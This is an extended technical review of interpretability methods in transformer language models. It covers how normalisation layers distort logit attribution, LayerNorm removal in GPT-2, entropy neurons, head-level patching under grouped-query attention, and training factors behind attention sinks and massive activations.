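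Suppose a stream has two coordinates, the model uses RMSNorm without a gain, and a token has output vector (5, 0). One head writes (6, 0) and the rest of the model writes (1, 1). The sum is (7, 1), its root mean square is 5, and the logit is 7. Attribution assigns 6 of this to the head and 1 to the rest. Without the head, the stream is (1, 1), the root mean square is 1, and the logit is 5. Removing the head therefore lowers the logit by 2, not 6. Removing the rest instead raises the logit slightly, to 7.07, although attribution gave the rest a positive contribution.

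Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the general rule. If an ablation changes a head's attributed contribution by $\Delta_{\text{head}}$ and the divisor from $S$ to $S'$, and nothing else responds, then

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\,\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta_{\text{head}}$$

In the example this is $4\times 7-5\times 6=-2$. The first term amplifies whatever the other components were already predicting, which hides part of the damage. Rushing and Nanda call such compensation self-repair. They estimate that the divisor could account for about 30% of it. Later heads and neurons also contribute.

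A clean test used a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M. Pythia's attention and MLP blocks run in parallel within a layer, so only the final normalisation comes after this head. On the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most to the correct logit, replacing its output with one from an unrelated text shrank the divisor in 91% of cases, and replacing it with zeros shrank the divisor in every case.

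### Which parts the next weights can absorb

LayerNorm combines four operations, and three of them are harmless for attribution. With $C=I-\frac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, the matrix that subtracts a vector's mean, a weight matrix $W$ with bias $a$ after LayerNorm computes

$$W\,\mathrm{LN}(x)+a=\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\big(W\,\mathrm{diag}(g)\,C\big)\,x+(Wb+a)$$

The bracketed matrix and bias are fixed, so a researcher can compute them once and discard the original parameters. Only the division by $\sigma$ must be done when the model runs.

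| Part | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | Next weights can absorb it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the mean | yes | no | yes |
| Dividing by the vector's size | yes | yes | no |
| Gain | yes | yes | yes |
| Bias | yes | no | yes |

GPT-2 can be rewritten exactly as an RMSNorm model. Every block and the output matrix read the residual stream through LayerNorm, which discards the mean, so subtracting the mean from everything that components write to the stream doesn't change the model's output. The stream then always has a mean of zero, which makes its standard deviation equal to its root mean square. LayerNorm therefore adds no nonlinearity beyond RMSNorm's. Subtracting the mean in this way would damage a Llama model, because RMSNorm keeps the mean and later weights may use it.

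### Removing LayerNorm from every size of GPT-2

If the divisor were the same for every token, LayerNorm could be merged into the weights that follow it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, replaced $\sigma$ with a fixed average $\bar\sigma$ and fine-tuned GPT-2 to work with it. An earlier paper, *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, did this for GPT-2 small with 500 million tokens.

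Baroni and colleagues replaced the divisors one at a time, because replacing them all at once damaged the model irreparably. They started with the MLP inputs, from the first layer to the last, then moved on to the inputs to queries and keys, the inputs to values, and finally the normalisation before the output matrix. In GPT-2 small, the 37 replacements took place between steps 20 and 104 of a 300-step run, which used about 157 million tokens. An extra loss term penalised differences in $\sigma$ between tokens, since one constant cannot replace $\sigma$ accurately if it varies widely.

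Fine-tuning alone can change a model's loss, so they also fine-tuned a control model for the same number of steps with LayerNorm intact. The table shows the loss on held-out text from OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data.

| GPT-2 size | Original | Fine-tuned, LayerNorm kept | Fine-tuned, LayerNorm removed | Cost of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
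| Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

For GPT-2 XL, the cost amounts to about 2.6% higher perplexity. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap.

GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm can fail on unfamiliar text. On The Pile, a broader collection than OpenWebText, its mean loss was 130, against 2.44 for the original model. Three of the 10,000 texts caused this high mean. They contain tabs and other control characters that OpenWebText lacks, and the model assigned almost no probability to them. A working final normalisation fixes the length of the vector multiplied by the output matrix, which bounds every logit and prevents losses of this size.

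The 2025 paper concludes that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". This is too strong, because all these models had LayerNorm throughout their original training. A later version, retitled *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, makes the narrower claim, which the evidence supports, that these models can do without it at inference.

### Attribution and attention sinks after the removal

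To test how much the divisor matters for attribution, Baroni and colleagues subtracted each attention head's output in turn from the final stream of GPT-2 small and recomputed the correct token's logit. They compared the change with the head's direct logit attribution on 1,000 texts. The average error was 49% of the average true effect in the original model and 58% in the fine-tuned control. It was exactly zero in the model without LayerNorm, where the logits are linear in the final stream.

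An error of 49% can put heads in the wrong order of importance, and the formula gives no reason to expect a smaller error in RMSNorm models. The exact attributions, however, describe the altered model. Baroni and colleagues advise caution in using that model as a stand-in for the original GPT-2, because their internals are similar but not identical.

Attribution patching did not improve. In ordinary activation patching, a researcher copies an activation from one run of the model into another and measures the change in the output, which takes a separate run for each component. Attribution patching estimates all these changes at once from a gradient:

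$$\Delta\approx\nabla_a f\cdot(a_{\text{clean}}-a_{\text{corrupted}})$$

Here $f$ measures the prediction and $a$ is the activation. On 480 "Mary and John" prompts, the method's errors were about as large without LayerNorm as with it. Many researchers had blamed LayerNorm for these errors, because the gradient vanishes along the direction in which normalisation discards information. The likely remaining causes are attention's softmax and the MLPs, both of which current models have.

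Removing LayerNorm also eliminated the unusually long first-token vector. In GPT-2 medium, that vector normally grows from a length of about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3, but after the removal it stayed between 300 and 500 in every layer. The extra loss term encourages this smaller length, but the same change occurred in runs without it. With a fixed divisor, blocks would receive the first token's vector at its full size, which is a reason for training to shorten it.

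The sinks mostly remained. The share of heads that gave the first token at least 30% of their attention fell only from 55.3% to 45.3%. This agrees with the results from models trained with dynamic tanh, which formed sinks without normalisation. The GPT-2 result is somewhat weaker evidence, because the model had already formed its sinks before the removal began.

### Neurons that work through the divisor

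Some neurons in GPT-2's last layer have large output vectors yet hardly favour any token over another. Gurnee and colleagues named them entropy neurons because they change the entropy, or spread, of the predicted probabilities. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how they do this.

In GPT-2 small, the output matrix's singular values drop nearly to zero for about the last dozen of the 768 directions in the stream, which form an effective null space. A neuron that writes there adds almost nothing directly to any logit, but it increases the norm of the stream. The final normalisation then divides the stream by a larger number, which shrinks all the logits together.

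In the two-coordinate example, let the stream be (1, 1) and let a rival token have a logit of zero. The first token's logit is 5, so its probability is 99.3%. If a neuron adds (0, 6), the stream becomes (1, 7), the divisor rises from 1 to 5 and the logit falls to 1. The token still ranks first, but its probability drops to 73%. Direct logit attribution assigns this neuron zero contribution to both tokens' logits.

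Stolfo and colleagues tested this by fixing each neuron's activation at its average, once with the divisor free to change and once with it frozen. Freezing the divisor made no significant difference for randomly chosen neurons, but it removed much of the effect for six entropy neurons in GPT-2 small, and nearly all of it for some of them.

One use of these neurons is to moderate confidence when text repeats. In texts where the same 100-token sequence appeared twice, Stolfo and colleagues capped neuron 2378's activation at its average over the first occurrence, and the entropy of GPT-2 small's predictions fell by up to 70%. The neuron's activation also depends on induction heads, since forcing one of these heads to attend only to the first token reduced it from about 9 to about 4. The neuron slightly raises the loss when the model is right but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently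 wrong.

After LayerNorm removal, this mechanism no longer works. Baroni and colleagues found the same three leading entropy neurons in GPT-2 medium before and after, still with large output vectors. Fixing their activations at the average raised the original model's loss but had no effect on the model without LayerNorm. That model was also more confident, with an entropy of 2.53 compared with 2.86. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the lower figure as 0.0019, but the interval it gives runs from 0.018 to 0.020.)

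Losing these neurons does not explain why the model without LayerNorm has a higher loss, though. When Baroni and colleagues disabled the top three in the GPT-2 small control, its entropy matched that of the model without LayerNorm, but their losses still differed by about 0.06, nearly the whole gap between the two models on the same kind of text.

The effects were much smaller in GPT-2 XL, where entropy fell from 2.396 to 2.381 and calibration error rose from 0.022 to 0.025. Entropy neurons already matter less in the larger GPT-2 models, possibly because their null space is less distinct.

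### Entropy neurons in RMSNorm models

The mechanism needs a divisor and a null space but no subtraction of the mean, so it should work with RMSNorm, and it does. Stolfo and colleagues measured how much of the strongest neurons' effect depended on the final divisor:

| | Around 80% | Around 30–40% |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | GPT-2 small, Phi-2 | Pythia 410M and 1B |
| RMSNorm | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 2B |

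Both types of normalisation appear in both columns, so the type doesn't explain the difference. Some of it might come from dropout, which randomly sets values to zero during training and so encourages a model to store information redundantly. Of two otherwise identical Pythia-160M models, the one trained with dropout had the more distinct null space.

In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) also found candidates in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. In Llama 3 8B, the candidates' output vectors are shorter than those of other neurons, the reverse of GPT-2, so a search using GPT-2's criterion of large output vectors would have missed them. The researchers instead looked for neurons whose effects vary little across logits and whose output vectors have a large share in the null space.

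They then gave models false statements, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy", followed by the same sentence with the last word missing. Disabling the neurons made the models copy the false statement more often. In the small model Phi-1.5, 2.5% of the answers that had matched neither the statement nor the model's own knowledge became copies, compared with 0.3% when random neurons were disabled. In Llama 3 8B, 6.2% of such answers became copies. In Mistral 7B, the effect was less distinct from that of disabling random neurons. They did not freeze the divisor, so the Llama 2 experiment is still the best evidence for the mechanism in an RMSNorm model.

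Chat training seems to leave these neurons in place. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports high overlap between the entropy neurons of base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B.

### Attempts on newer designs

The closest attempt on a current design comes from Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*. They trained models with RMSNorm, RoPE and SwiGLU on simple children's stories and phased out normalisation during training. Each layer computes

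$$\lambda\,\frac{x}{\mathrm{rms}(x)}\odot g+(1-\lambda)\,c\,x\odot\tilde g$$

where $c$ is a constant, $\tilde g$ is a second learned gain, and $\lambda$ falls from 1 to 0. At the end, the next weights can absorb the whole layer. With six seeds per size, removing all normalisation inside the blocks raised the loss by 0.7% to 1.5%. These models have only 1 to 30 million parameters, and Kanavalau and colleagues say that the results don't establish that the method works at billions.

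They recommend keeping the final normalisation because it prevents a model from lowering its loss just by making the last vector longer. Without it, a longer vector enlarges every logit, which lowers the loss whenever the right token is already ahead. For example, if the right token's logit is 2 above that of a single rival, its probability is 88%, and doubling both logits raises it to 98%. In models without final normalisation, logits grew rapidly unless an added loss term kept the vector's size near a target. When the team applied their method to GPT-2 XL, the loss on The Pile was 2.53 with the final LayerNorm and 2.65 without it, so removing that layer need not produce a loss of 130.

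A drawback of this recommendation for interpretability is that it keeps the final divisor, which makes direct logit attribution inexact and which entropy neurons use. Removing only the other divisors still simplifies the paths between components.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) removed all 25 normalisation layers from a model of GPT-2's size that uses sparsemax, an alternative to softmax that can set attention weights to exactly zero. The loss rose by only 0.0087. But the model without normalisation had 5,000 more training steps than the model it was compared with, which may have offset part of the increase from removing the layers.

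Nobody seems to have removed normalisation from a released Llama or Qwen model. Baroni and colleagues say in their slides that it is an open question whether removal works beyond GPT-2 XL and Pythia. Massive activations are an obvious difficulty, because the same constant would have to work for every token.

### Query-key and output normalisation

Qwen3 adds divisors inside attention. Leaving out gains and rotations, its scores are

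$$s_{t,j}\propto\frac{q_t\cdot k_j}{\mathrm{rms}(q_t)\,\mathrm{rms}(k_j)}$$

In GPT-2, once a researcher freezes the divisor at the block's input, a key is a sum of contributions from earlier components. In Qwen3, each contribution also depends on the length of the whole key vector, because the model normalises the key itself. Qwen3 8B normalises 32 queries and 8 keys per layer. Including the normalisations at its block inputs and after the last block, it has 1,513 divisors for each token, compared with 25 in GPT-2 small.

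On the other hand, QK-norm makes one of the older divisors redundant. Qwen3's queries and keys have no biases, so dividing the block's input by $S$ divides the whole query by $S$, and the second normalisation cancels it:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(W_Q x/S)=\mathrm{RMSNorm}(W_Q x)$$

Freezing the input divisor for queries and keys should therefore make no difference, except through the tiny constant $\epsilon$. The divisors to remove would be those applied to the queries and keys themselves.

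Output normalisation, which Olmo 3 and Gemma 4 use, affects direct logit attribution itself. If the heads in a layer produce outputs $o_1,o_2,\dots$, GPT-2 adds each of them to the stream unchanged. With normalisation on the block's output, head $i$ contributes

$$g\odot\frac{o_i}{\mathrm{rms}\big(\sum_j o_j\big)}$$

Suppose one head writes (6, 0), another writes (1, 1), and the gain is 1. RMSNorm divides their sum, (7, 1), by 5, so the second head contributes (0.2, 0.2) to the normalized vector. If we ablate the first head, the divisor falls to 1 and the second head contributes (1, 1), five times as much, although its own output hasn't changed. An ablation in such a model therefore measures both the loss of one head and the amplification of the others. The same applies to neurons in an MLP.

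An entropy neuron would also have to work differently in Olmo 3. The last MLP's output has a nearly fixed size, so a neuron in it can't lengthen the stream just by writing a large vector. It could still turn more of that output towards the null space, which would weaken the MLP's other contributions to the logits and might lower confidence. Freezing the two divisors separately would show whether any of Olmo 3's neurons do this.

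## Grouped-query attention and where circuits are found

Before attributing a prediction to components, a researcher has to decide what counts as one component. In GPT-2 the natural choice is the attention head, because each head has its own queries, keys and values. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes the best-known GPT-2 circuit in terms of single heads, and sorts the heads that complete the "Mary and John" sentences into seven categories. Under grouped-query attention, several heads share keys and values, so some interventions can no longer target a single head. Venkatesh's claim that this sharing concentrates circuits in fewer heads depends heavily on what he counts as a head.

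### Which procedures still work on single heads

In Qwen3 8B, the 32 query heads in each layer form eight groups of four consecutive heads, so the whole model has 1,152 query heads but only 288 sets of keys and values. The output of head $h$ in group $g$ is

$$o_t^{(h)}=W_O^{(h)}\sum_{j\le t}a_{t,j}^{(h)}\,v_j^{(g)}$$

Each head has its own attention weights $a^{(h)}$ and output matrix $W_O^{(h)}$, but all four heads in the group share the values $v^{(g)}$. Setting those values to zero therefore sets the output of all four heads to zero.

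| Procedure | Heads affected in GPT-2 | Heads affected in Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or blocking an attention pattern | 1 | 1 |
| Ablating or patching a head's output | 1 | 1 |
| Patching a query | 1 | 1 |
| Patching a key or value | 1 | 4 |
| Changing a key or value weight | 1 | 4 |

Attention patterns are as easy to use as they are in GPT-2. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) scored all 208 query heads of Gemma 2 2B for induction. The strongest head, in layer 15, scored 0.94, and the paper also highlights one head in each of layers 4, 17 and 22. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) blocked only the induction pattern in 1% of the induction heads of Llama 3 8B. Performance on pattern-matching tasks fell about as much as when those heads were removed.

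Output patching can also distinguish between heads that share values. Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, gave Qwen2.5 3B questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" and swapped the two numbers. In layer 24, copying head 5's output from the original run into the swapped run restored 37% of the difference between the two answers, and copying head 7's output restored 20%. These two heads share keys and values with six others in that layer, none of which restored more than about 7%.

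Patching keys and values is less precise when query heads share them. *A Implies B* (2024) describes a head in layer 23 of Gemma 2 9B as moving information about a logical rule, because patching its values changed the answer while patching its queries and keys had little effect. Each key-value head in that model serves two query heads, so an ordinary value patch also affects the other query head. For Mistral 7B, the paper reports patches to whole groups as well as single heads, because the other heads in a group can compensate when only one is patched.

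The TransformerLens library stores one set of keys and values per group and copies them to the query heads when it computes attention. An optional setting makes the copies earlier, so a researcher can change one head's keys without changing those of the other heads in its group. This is a valid way to test how one head uses a key, but no change to the model's actual key weights would have the same effect. *QK-Wanda* (2026), a method for deleting unimportant weights, therefore scores a key weight by its effect on every query head in the group.

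The library also returns one value matrix per query head for each layer, although only 8 of the 32 in Qwen3 8B are distinct. Comparing these matrices directly would therefore produce perfect matches, whatever the heads had learned. Comparing the product of each head's value and output matrices is safer, because that product differs from head to head.

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, used that product to look for 20 relations, such as country to capital. For each head they computed

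$$M=E\,W_{VO}\,U$$

where $E$ holds the token embeddings, $W_{VO}$ is the combined value and output matrix, and $U$ is the output embedding matrix. Row "France" of $M$ estimates which tokens the head promotes when it attends to "France". In Llama 3.1, heads in the same group often promote the same relation, or one promotes it and another suppresses it. This is what one would expect from heads that read the same information through a shared value matrix and write it through matrices of their own.

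### The comparison of Pythia and Qwen2.5

Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, whose heads don't share keys or values, with three Qwen2.5 models. The three tasks were the "Mary and John" sentences, induction on 200 random token sequences, and recall of single-token facts from a set of 493, such as the chemical symbol for gold. Venkatesh measured localisation by counting how many heads had to be ablated, starting with the most important, to remove 80% of the model's performance.

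For facts, the study used two sets per model, one with all the facts the model could recall and one with the facts all three models in its family could recall. The second column below follows from the models' head counts and the kind of ablation used, and is not in the paper's results.

| Model | Query heads silenced per ablation | Names | Induction | Facts the model knows | Facts the family knows |
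|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 1 | 5 | over 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 1 | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1 | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

(Pythia 160M could not do the induction task to begin with. For Qwen2.5 0.5B, the paper's text gives eight ablations for facts where its table gives one.)

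Some single ablations had large effects. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, one moved the correct name's logit from 1.37 above the wrong name's to 1.03 below it. In the 1.5B and 7B models, the critical heads for both names and facts were in the first layer. For facts, Venkatesh describes this as a phase transition between 0.5B and 1.5B.

Venkatesh concludes that attention design is a better predictor of how concentrated a circuit is than model size. Since most large models now share keys and values, he expects them to be easier to analyse than researchers assume. He also reports that the important heads in Qwen2.5 stay the same for easier and harder facts, whereas those in Pythia change. He argues that this consistency would make circuits in models like Qwen2.5 more reliable for safety monitoring.

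### One ablation can silence seven heads

The ablation sets values to zero, and heads in a group share values, so in Qwen2.5 it removes a whole group. This shows in the paper's list of important heads. The top five for names in Qwen2.5 1.5B are heads 6 to 10 of the first layer, which belong to the group of heads 6 to 11. The top five in each of the other two Qwen2.5 models also belong to a single group.

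Counting query heads reverses the result for names, with six or seven in Qwen2.5 and two to five in Pythia. For induction, six ablations disable up to 36 query heads in Qwen2.5 1.5B and up to 42 in the 7B model, compared with 22 and 28 in the two larger Pythia models. These Qwen2.5 counts could be lower because some of the six ablations may be in the same group.

Treating the key-value head as the unit of ablation doesn't make results comparable across models, because more sharing makes each ablation larger even if the circuit stays the same. Qwen2.5 1.5B has only 56 key-value heads, so ablating one affects 1.8% of them, while Pythia 1.4B has 384, so ablating two affects 0.5%. *Periodic Weak Spots* (2026) gives the limiting case for a layer with 16 query heads. With four key-value heads, one knockout replaces the outputs of four query heads, and with a single key-value head, it replaces the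 layer's entire attention output.

The result for facts mostly holds after this correction. Six or seven heads are still far fewer than the 36 to 135 in most of the Pythia figures, although Pythia 6.9B needed only four on the facts it knew. However, the critical group in the two larger Qwen2.5 models is in the first layer. Every later layer builds on that layer's output, so damage there might harm performance on almost any task. The study's controls don't rule this out, because they ablated heads in other layers. Measuring the loss on ordinary text after ablating the first-layer group would show whether the damage is that general.

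It is also unclear how much of the first layer had to be ablated. The paper's text attributes a 97.2% loss of accuracy in Qwen2.5 1.5B to one key-value head, but its table gives the same figure for ablating all attention heads in the layer.

### Fragile circuits and small circuits

Even with equal units, the number of ablations measures how easily a task breaks, which can differ from the size of the circuit. If a task needs 50 heads in sequence and has no backups, removing any one head breaks it, so the count would be 1 even though a researcher would have to understand all 50. A circuit of two heads with three backups would get a higher count.

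The test that bears on tractability keeps a small set of components and ablates everything else. Mueller and colleagues use such a test in their benchmark. For a circuit $C$ in a model $N$, they define faithfulness as

$$f=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ compares the logits of two answers and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated. They compute $f$ for circuits that contain from 0.1% to 100% of the connections between components, so a larger model gets no penalty for having more heads. They also replace components with their values on an altered prompt, which keeps each one at a value it could really take. Setting values to zero offers no such guarantee.

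Overlap between the sets of facts tested is a simpler explanation for the stability result than grouped-query attention. The 230 facts that all three Qwen2.5 models knew make up 70% of those the 7B model knew, so the two sets are largely the same. For Pythia 6.9B, the shared set is 84 of 357 facts, or 24%, so results on the two sets can differ much more.

The prompts for facts also differed. Pythia's were sentences to complete, while Qwen2.5's used a question-and-answer format. Venkatesh concedes that the two families were trained differently, but they also differ in MLP type, normalisation and the share of coordinates that RoPE rotates, and Pythia runs attention and MLP blocks in parallel. The design can't separate the effects of any of these differences from the effect of sharing keys and values.

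### Evidence from other models that share keys and values

If sharing keys and values were enough to concentrate circuits, other models with grouped-query attention should have concentrated circuits too. All six models in the number-comparison study by Bhardia and colleagues use grouped-query attention. The table gives the share of the answer difference that each of a model's three strongest heads restored on its own.

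| Model | Strongest head | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the computation is localised in the Qwen models and distributed in the other two. The measurements support this for Gemma, where no head stands out, and Gemma is the clearest evidence that sharing keys and values is not enough to concentrate a circuit. Llama's strongest head stands out more than Qwen2.5 7B's does, so the conclusion that Llama's computation is distributed depends on a second test. The two leading principal components of Llama's residual stream already separate "Yes" from "No" prompts at layer 13, before the strongest head acts in layer 15. In the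 Qwen models, the separation appears only after the layer with the strongest heads. However, a signal can exist outside the two leading components, so its absence from a plot doesn't prove that those heads create it.

Elhelo and Geva's ablations are consistent with this. They zeroed the outputs of the heads that promote a relation, up to 150 heads in Llama 3.1 8B. In Pythia 12B, this reduced accuracy on capitals from 97% to zero, while removing random heads left it at 95%. Accuracy often fell less in Llama 3.1 than in the other models, but for 9 of 11 relations it fell more than it did on unrelated tasks or when random heads were removed. In every model they compared, many heads promoted the same relation to varying degrees.

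Circuit analysis works in fairly large models with shared keys and values. *A Implies B* found four kinds of head that carry out successive steps of a logic problem in Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B. The 27B model also has heads for the logical operators "and" and "or" that seem absent or unimportant in the 9B model. These results support Venkatesh's optimism about studying larger models, but the paper doesn't compare these models with ones whose heads have their own keys.

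Nobody seems to have repeated Venkatesh's comparison on matched models, though there are two ways to make them. *GQA* (2023), the paper that introduced grouped-query attention, converts a trained model by averaging the key and value heads within each group. Researchers could convert a Pythia model this way, continue training it alongside an unconverted copy, and count circuits in both. They could also train matched models from scratch, as *Cost-Optimal Grouped-Query Attention for Long-Context Modeling* (2025) did with models of the same size, including 1.2 billion parameters, but different numbers of query and key-value heads. Adding query heads lowered the loss more than adding the same number of key-value heads, but the paper did not examine circuits.

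### Compressed keys and values

In multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek's models use, patching a token's compressed key-value vector can affect every head in the layer. A related problem arises in Gemma 4 31B's full-attention layers, where eight query heads share a key that also serves as the value. Patching this shared vector before the key and value paths split changes both where the heads attend and what they copy.

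*Through the Bottleneck* examined what the compressed vector contains in a 114-million-parameter model. At layer 12, a linear probe could tell whether a token referred to a character in a story with 95.5% accuracy from either the 128-number compressed vector or the full residual stream. For a token's position, sorted into 16 ranges, accuracy was 21.7% from the compressed vector and 37.2% from the stream. Guessing would give 6.25%, so the compressed vector keeps some information about position, and the paper's description of it as holding only content is too strong.

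The paper also suggests that compression explains why all five induction heads it found are in layer 12. The strongest gave only 25% of its attention to the expected tokens. The paper had only one training run and no matched model with ordinary attention for comparison, so this could easily be a peculiarity of that model.

### Recurrent layers

In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) disabled the attention layers in three models that combine attention with recurrent layers (two RecurrentGemma models and one Jamba model). Accuracy at retrieving a fact from the prompt fell to zero, and the recurrent layers did not compensate. Keeping 15% of the attention heads kept retrieval nearly perfect and preserved 84% of the models' performance on MMLU. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) likewise found that steering two hybrid models worked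 mainly through their attention heads, for facts in the prompt and for facts learned in training.

Michalak and Abreu conclude that retrieval depends exclusively on attention, but their ablation can't show how the model forms the queries that the attention heads use. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) examines this in hybrids that use linear attention, a kind of recurrent layer, and finds that the linear layers help build the query and the softmax layers perform the lookup. Similarly, in GPT-2's induction circuit, earlier layers prepare the information that an induction head matches. In a hybrid such as Qwen3.5, the attention patterns would therefore show which tokens a retrieval circuit attends to, but explaining why it attends to them would also require studying the recurrent layers.

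## Training length, data and random seed as rival explanations

Venkatesh's two model families differ in training as well as in whether their heads share keys and values. Almost any comparison between GPT-2 and a current model has the same problem, which is serious because training alone can change attention sinks and massive activations as much as some design changes do.

### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-2's training

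Radford and colleagues built GPT-2's training set, WebText, from pages linked on Reddit, keeping only links with a score of at least 3. They excluded links created after December 2017, duplicates and all Wikipedia pages, leaving slightly over 8 million documents. Each training step used 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or 524,288 tokens. They tuned each model's learning rate by hand. All four model sizes still underfitted WebText, and more training would have improved them.

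The GPT-2 paper does not give the number of training steps or passes over the data. According to the *GPT-2* model card that Hugging Face wrote to supplement OpenAI's own, OpenAI did not disclose the duration or exact details of training.

WebText's size in tokens is easier to estimate. OpenWebText, its public recreation, also has about 8 million documents, and Mintlify's *Reproducing GPT-2* counts 9.04 billion tokens in it. At GPT-2's batch size, one pass over that many tokens takes about 17,000 steps. The guide uses 600,000 slightly smaller steps, or about 300 billion tokens, which is 33 passes. This doesn't show how long OpenAI trained GPT-2.

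According to Wikipedia's *GPT-2* article, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy has said that the company trained GPT-2 on 32 TPU v3 chips for a week. Hugging Face gives 256 TPU v3 cores for the larger model, which agrees if Karpathy was counting units of eight cores. We would need to know how efficiently the hardware ran to convert this into a number of tokens. The figure also appears to be for the largest GPT-2, while most interpretability work uses the smallest.

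### Tokens per parameter

A common measure of how heavily a model was trained is its number of training tokens per parameter. Some recent small models have very high ratios. Google DeepMind trained its 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 model on 6 trillion tokens and the 1-billion-parameter one on 2 trillion, according to the *Gemma 3 270M IT* model card. Liquid AI, which develops small models for phones and laptops, trained its LFM2 models on 10 to 12 trillion tokens, according to the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025). For their successors, it reports 28 trillion tokens in *LFM2.5-350M* (2026), 19 trillion in *LFM2.5-230M* and 34 trillion in *LFM2.5-2.6B*.

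| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, if one pass over WebText | 124 million | 9 billion | 73 |
| GPT-2 small, if 300 billion tokens | 124 million | 300 billion | 2,400 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1 billion | 2 trillion | 2,000 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 270 million | 6 trillion | 22,000 |
| LFM2 350M | 350 million | 10 trillion | 29,000 |
| LFM2.5 350M | 350 million | 28 trillion | 80,000 |
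| LFM2.5 230M | 230 million | 19 trillion | 83,000 |
| LFM2.5 2.6B | 2.69 billion | 34 trillion | 13,000 |

The comparison depends heavily on how long GPT-2 small was trained, which is uncertain. If it was trained on one pass over WebText, it had far fewer training tokens per parameter than any other model in the table. If it was trained on 300 billion tokens, it had slightly more per parameter than Gemma 3 1B, though Gemma 3 270M still had nine times as many as GPT-2 small.

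The ratio also depends on whether it includes embedding parameters. Google's *Introducing Gemma 3 270M* attributes 170 million of that model's parameters to embeddings and 100 million to its transformer blocks. Counting only the blocks raises the model's ratio to 60,000. GPT-2 small has about 85 million parameters in its blocks, so its two ratios become 106 and 3,500.

Developers don't train all sizes of a model family equally either. Gemma 3 270M was trained on 11 times as many tokens per parameter as Gemma 3 1B, so a researcher who compares the two to study the effect of size is also comparing different amounts of training.

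### When sinks appear during training

Attention sinks take some training to appear. In the 60-million-parameter Llama-style models that Gu and colleagues trained, sinks emerged between steps 1,000 and 2,000, after 1 to 2 billion tokens, and then became more common. The full run took 20,000 steps of about a million tokens each, which meant about four passes through the 5 billion tokens of training data.

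Other components form at a similar stage. Li found that previous-token heads appeared in two Pythia models between about 1 and 4 billion tokens. Even a single pass over WebText would have taken GPT-2 past both points, though the timing could vary with model size and learning rate. Training length is therefore unlikely to explain why one model has one of these phenomena and another lacks it entirely. It is much more likely to explain differences in strength.

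In the clearest example, Sun and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. The share of heads with a sink rose from 46.0% to 63.3%, while the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 1,848. Perplexity improved from 10.1 to 9.5.

Differences in training length could seriously distort a comparison between designs. After 100 billion tokens, the version with GELU MLPs had sinks in 69.3% of its heads, 23 points more than the SwiGLU version. The gap would have been only 6 points if the SwiGLU model had been trained for twice as long as the GELU model. The GELU model would also have had much larger massive activations in that comparison, although the two designs are close when trained equally.

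These models are still lightly trained by current standards, with about 14 and 29 tokens per parameter at the stated budgets. The experiment doesn't show whether sinks would keep spreading, or massive activations keep shrinking, at 20,000 tokens per parameter.

### Too little data

The amount of distinct text affects whether attention sinks form, as does the number of training steps. Gu and colleagues kept the batch size and number of steps fixed but trained some models on less text, repeating it more often. The model trained on 50 million tokens went through them about 400 times. With 50 or 100 million tokens, fewer than 1% of heads had sinks at any point in training.

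They conclude that the cause is the amount of data, not overfitting, in which a model fits its training text at the expense of other text. This is hard to establish from these runs because the models with little data began to overfit between steps 1,000 and 2,000, the same steps at which sinks appear in the model with 5 billion tokens. A better test would prevent overfitting without adding data.

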